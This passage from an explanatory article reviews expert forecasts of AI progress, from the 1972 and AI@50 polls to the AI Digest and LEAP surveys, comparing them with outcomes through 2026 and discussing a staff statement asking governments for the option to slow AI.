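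The statement's website lists 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The total varied by day, with Stan (2026) reporting 1,134 at the launch on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and Fortune (2026) reporting more than 1,200 a day later.

These signatures record only the people who agreed to sign, so they are not equivalent to a survey of more than a thousand people. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, missed the statement, feared for their careers, or agreed with it but disliked the wording. The number of people who considered signing is also unknown, so the share who signed can't be calculated. If 5,000 employees had seriously considered it, the 1,171 who signed would be 23% of them, but if 50,000 had, they would be about 2%. The 2023 survey had a low response rate, but it recorded the views of both people who wanted faster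 progress and people who wanted slower progress.

The statement calls for the *option* to slow down, so the 1,171 people who signed it didn't necessarily want to slow down. An employee who thinks the current pace is fine could still want governments to be able to reduce it. Fortune calls the statement's language careful and slightly vague. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination".

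The signatures show that senior people at competing companies were willing to put their names to a public warning about their own industry's work, which an anonymous survey can't measure. Signing could hurt them, and it makes it hard to argue that only outsiders are concerned.

AI Impacts' surveys give some idea of how widely researchers shared the worry behind the statement. Respondents considered the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct, so the idea was already respectable among published researchers ten years before the statement. However, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at every profession would follow within two years of HLMI.

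In September 2026 several well-known researchers went further than the statement. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10%, but called the risk from present models low.

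Such warnings have the same limitation as the famous predictions of the 1960s, because they come from people who volunteered them. More than a third of the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Hubinger's 10% differs from their estimates because it covers only the next ten years. The 2023 questions allowed a century or set no limit, so they can't show how many researchers would have given 10% to the shorter period.

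## Comparing the forecasts with what happened

More than half of the answers to the main question in the 1972 poll have now expired without coming true. Most of the AI@50 votes on human intelligence are still open:

| Poll | Answer | People who gave it | Years covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 20 years or less | about 16 | to 1992 | Wrong |
| 1972 | 20 to 50 years | about 19 | to 2022 | Wrong |
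| 1972 | More than 50 years | about 25 | after 2022 | Right so far, but has no end date |
| AI@50 | Within 10 years | 6 | to 2016 | Wrong |
| AI@50 | Between 11 and 25 years | 3 | 2017 to 2031 | Open |
| AI@50 | Between 26 and 50 years | 14 | 2032 to 2056 | Open |
| AI@50 | More than 50 years | 50 | after 2056 | Open |
| AI@50 | Never | 50 | | Open; events could refute it but never confirm it |

The 19 people who chose 20 to 50 years in 1972 could still have been right when Grace wrote about the poll in 2015. That period ended in 2022, and they were wrong, though perhaps not by much. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later AI systems are solving mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. Michie never defined "adult human level", so on a generous reading these respondents may have been a few years too optimistic. A stricter reading could include Michie's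 own example of an errand to the tobacconist, which requires a body that can cope with a blocked staircase.

Twelve AI@50 respondents thought that within ten years scientists would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. That deadline has also passed, and scientists still do not understand it that well. The audience as a whole expected this understanding to come before machines with every human ability, but so far machines have improved far more than scientists' understanding of the brain has.

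Answers to probability questions are harder to prove wrong. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median of 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, and the 2016 survey's figure for its more demanding version was 2025. Both years passed without such a machine, as someone who gives an event a 10% chance would expect.

### Products and milestones

The experts in the 1973 Delphi study expected a talking typewriter, with no more errors than a human typist, by the mid-1980s. It came about 37 years late. In a 2023 review of AI milestones, the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged that machines could transcribe speech as well as a typical person, mainly because of Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI rated Whisper very close to professional transcribers but not equal to them, so the delay would be longer on a strict reading of the Delphi wording.

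The experts expected a universal game player by 1980, but in February 2023 Rethink Priorities still found no system that could win at any randomly chosen computer game. Their forecast for identification, which they expected in the late 1970s, was better. Police forces had automatic fingerprint matching by the 1980s, although face recognition wasn't reliable until the 2010s.

At AGI-09, by contrast, the respondents' dates were too late for at least one of the milestones. They gave 2030 as the median year for passing a third-grade exam, and chatbots could do that several years ago. The other two milestones depend on the wording:

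- **Turing test (median 2040).** Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. However, some of the AGI-09 respondents had an hour-long conversation in mind.
- **Nobel-quality research (median 2045).** The 2024 chemistry prize went partly to two developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The committee honoured the people who built the system, so AlphaFold counts only if the milestone includes research done with AI. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a stronger case, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

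### Thirty-two tasks from the 2016 survey

Researchers in the 2016 survey also estimated when narrow tasks such as folding laundry and writing a bestseller would be "feasible". A task was feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Rethink Priorities checked 32 of these tasks in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved 10, compared with the roughly nine implied by the median forecasts.

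The review also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probabilities. If pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for n events is

B = ((p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²) / n

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to arrive 1.5 times as fast (0.29), so their general sense of the pace was good.

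But 0.21 is an unimpressive score. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215. The score may be partly due to the method, which rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the researchers had stated. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first. AI had achieved four of the eight tasks they had given at least a 50% chance of being achieved by then, and six of the other 24. The four it had not achieved were folding laundry and playing three kinds of computer game. The six it achieved earlier than expected all involved language, code or video.

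Several verdicts are debatable. The StarCraft task required an AI to beat "the best human players" at least half the time, which could mean professionals in general or the best player in the world. Rethink Priorities first counted it as achieved, then changed its mind after a reader's comment. This change and one other moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

A commenter who had scored the same tasks independently also found the 2016 forecasts well calibrated, but called the 2022 survey's answers "total garbage". Its respondents had predicted that AI would take five years to do several tasks that ChatGPT did within months, and at least one that AI could already do. The commenter suspected that the earlier success was luck. Many researchers may also not closely follow work outside their own area, so their dates could be reasonable on average and still miss a sudden advance.

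The 2023 verdicts are now out of date. Rethink Priorities had found no good evidence that ChatGPT, then three months old, could write a school essay that earned high marks, and few teachers would agree now. The researchers' forecasts also now require more tasks to be feasible. For 28 of the 32 tasks, their median date for an even chance was 2026 or earlier. Those 28 include running a 5-kilometre race faster than a human and assembling any LEGO set.

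### Famous mathematical problems

The forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave AI an even chance of winning the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, by 2051, and of producing and proving theorems fit for top journals by 2066. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem later than HLMI, which they expected in 2047. When AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

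In September 2026, 21 months after that survey, AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. Todd notes that formal validation of the result could take several years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. Whether AI has reached the 2016 theorem milestone is still debatable, because the milestone required AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and most of these problems came from mathematicians. The median forecast was about 40 years too late for the proving part, although the same researchers had given a 10% chance that AI would reach the whole milestone by 2026.

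### Patterns in published predictions

In 2012, long before most predictions could be checked, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for signs of unreliability in the predictions themselves. Their paper, *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, used a collection that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had commissioned. The collection contained 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950.

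More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like earlier predictions that had already failed, and like those of non-experts. Grace reported in 2016 that the comparison with non-experts was mistaken because of a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

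They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", a suggestion that people predict exciting technologies just in time to benefit from them. They compared each predicted date with the year in which someone of the predictor's age could expect to die. If the law held, many predictions would fall shortly before the predictor's expected death, but they found no such cluster.

Muehlhauser later objected that the collection was too narrow to support strong conclusions about any pattern. A later version had 65 individual forecasts, including 18 from the 1990s futurists and 23 from Kruel's interviews. One of those futurists had co-founded MIRI, whose website LessWrong published most of the interviews. Contractors who knew the machine learning community better might have found quite different forecasts.

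The polls support his objection. At AI@50, only three of 123 people chose 11 to 25 years, and the 2016 survey's estimate was 45 years. The 2023 estimate of 24 years falls within the range, but it followed a sudden drop rather than a run of similar estimates. The cluster seems more typical of people who publish predictions than of researchers in general.

### Forecasts for a single year

Some newer surveys ask about events that are close enough to check. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Many of the questions used benchmarks, which are standard tests with published scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later compared the median forecasts with the results:

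| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks (an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: computer security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
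| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% or less | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect, but much of its accuracy came from the survey's timing. Halfway through the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. That was already higher than the median forecast earlier respondents had given for a year later. Later respondents gave much higher forecasts, which raised the combined median to 40%.

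Other errors came partly from the information in the survey. The Cybench starting score of 35% was too low, because a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure was also out of date; the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

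Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and both happened. The median for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was 30%. Epoch AI counts this as having happened too, but Binksmith and colleagues had expected to mark the question as ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025.

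The respondents, whom AI Digest had recruited mostly through X and its own newsletter, were not typical researchers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their fairly good benchmark forecasts do not show that these views are correct. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the benchmarks, though the difference was not statistically significant. Two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about HLMI if one of them thinks high scores are weak evidence that AI can replace human workers.

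### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028 so that the Forecasting Research Institute can find out whose forecasts are most accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts 339 experts, and *Introducing LEAP* lists them as 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The panel also includes 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mainly on geopolitics.

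For most numerical questions, panelists give a middle estimate and two others, one that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below and one with a 25% chance of being exceeded. A panelist can therefore be wrong about the middle figure and still have described the uncertainty well. These were some of the median expert's first forecasts for 2030:

- AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States, up from about 4% in late 2024.
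- AI would use 7% of US electricity.
- Driverless cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips.
- The best FrontierMath score would be 75%.

Individual experts disagreed widely, but their professions explained little of the disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between the four expert groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This is evidence against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI progress and people in the industry are optimistic.

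#### A share of votes reported as a probability

Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average estimates were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. Murphy and colleagues first reported the second figure as a "23% chance" of rapid progress, which the institute had to reword.

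Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The share of "rapid" votes a panelist expects can differ widely from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she sees a 10% chance of a plainly rapid world, in which 90% of the panel would vote "rapid", and a 90% chance of a slower one, in which 15% would. Her expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, close to the published figure, although she gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. The two numbers are sure to match only if the whole panel would agree about which scenario had happened.

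Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, at first defended calling the figures probabilities, but agreed to add that they referred to the best-matching scenario. Murphy explained that asking about other panelists' votes let the institute reward accurate answers to a question with no objective result. By 2 December the institute had changed the report further, to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress has been rapid.

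Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included AI that could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee. Panelists who expected less had no lower option, and the scenarios may have pulled estimates upwards. Murphy replied that people could still choose "slow" as the closest match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The correction did not change the scenarios, so this objection still applies to both the 23% and the 28%.

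#### First results

Many of the panel's early forecasts about what AI can do have turned out too low. The score on FrontierMath reached 94% in September 2026, according to Todd, a panelist who had forecast 32% for the end of that year. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030.

In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched this score soon after the survey closed. The result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five.

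Experts were still underestimating the pace of AI progress in spring 2026. They forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an Anthropic model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in a test before the survey closed.

The Millennium Prize forecast is harder to judge. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving one of the problems by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 holds up, 10% will look far too low. But many panelists who gave low figures were thinking about the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. If the question resolves only when the institute awards the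 prize, they could still be right about 2027.

Superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars evidently doesn't carry over fully to AI, where they have done no better than the experts. In an earlier tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, they gave probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks. Experts gave 21%, 25% and 44%, which were also too low.

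Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. The evidence is good, but early results exaggerate the error. A forecast of 75% by 2030 can be proved too low in 2026, but it can't be proved too high until 2030 is over. Questions with a fixed date in the near future avoid this problem. In the AI Digest survey, where every question ended on the same day, forecasts were clearly too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too high on SWE-bench and public concern. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

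Leaders of AI companies erred in the opposite direction, though Todd thinks only slightly. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but no such system appeared by then. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That forecast has another year to come true.
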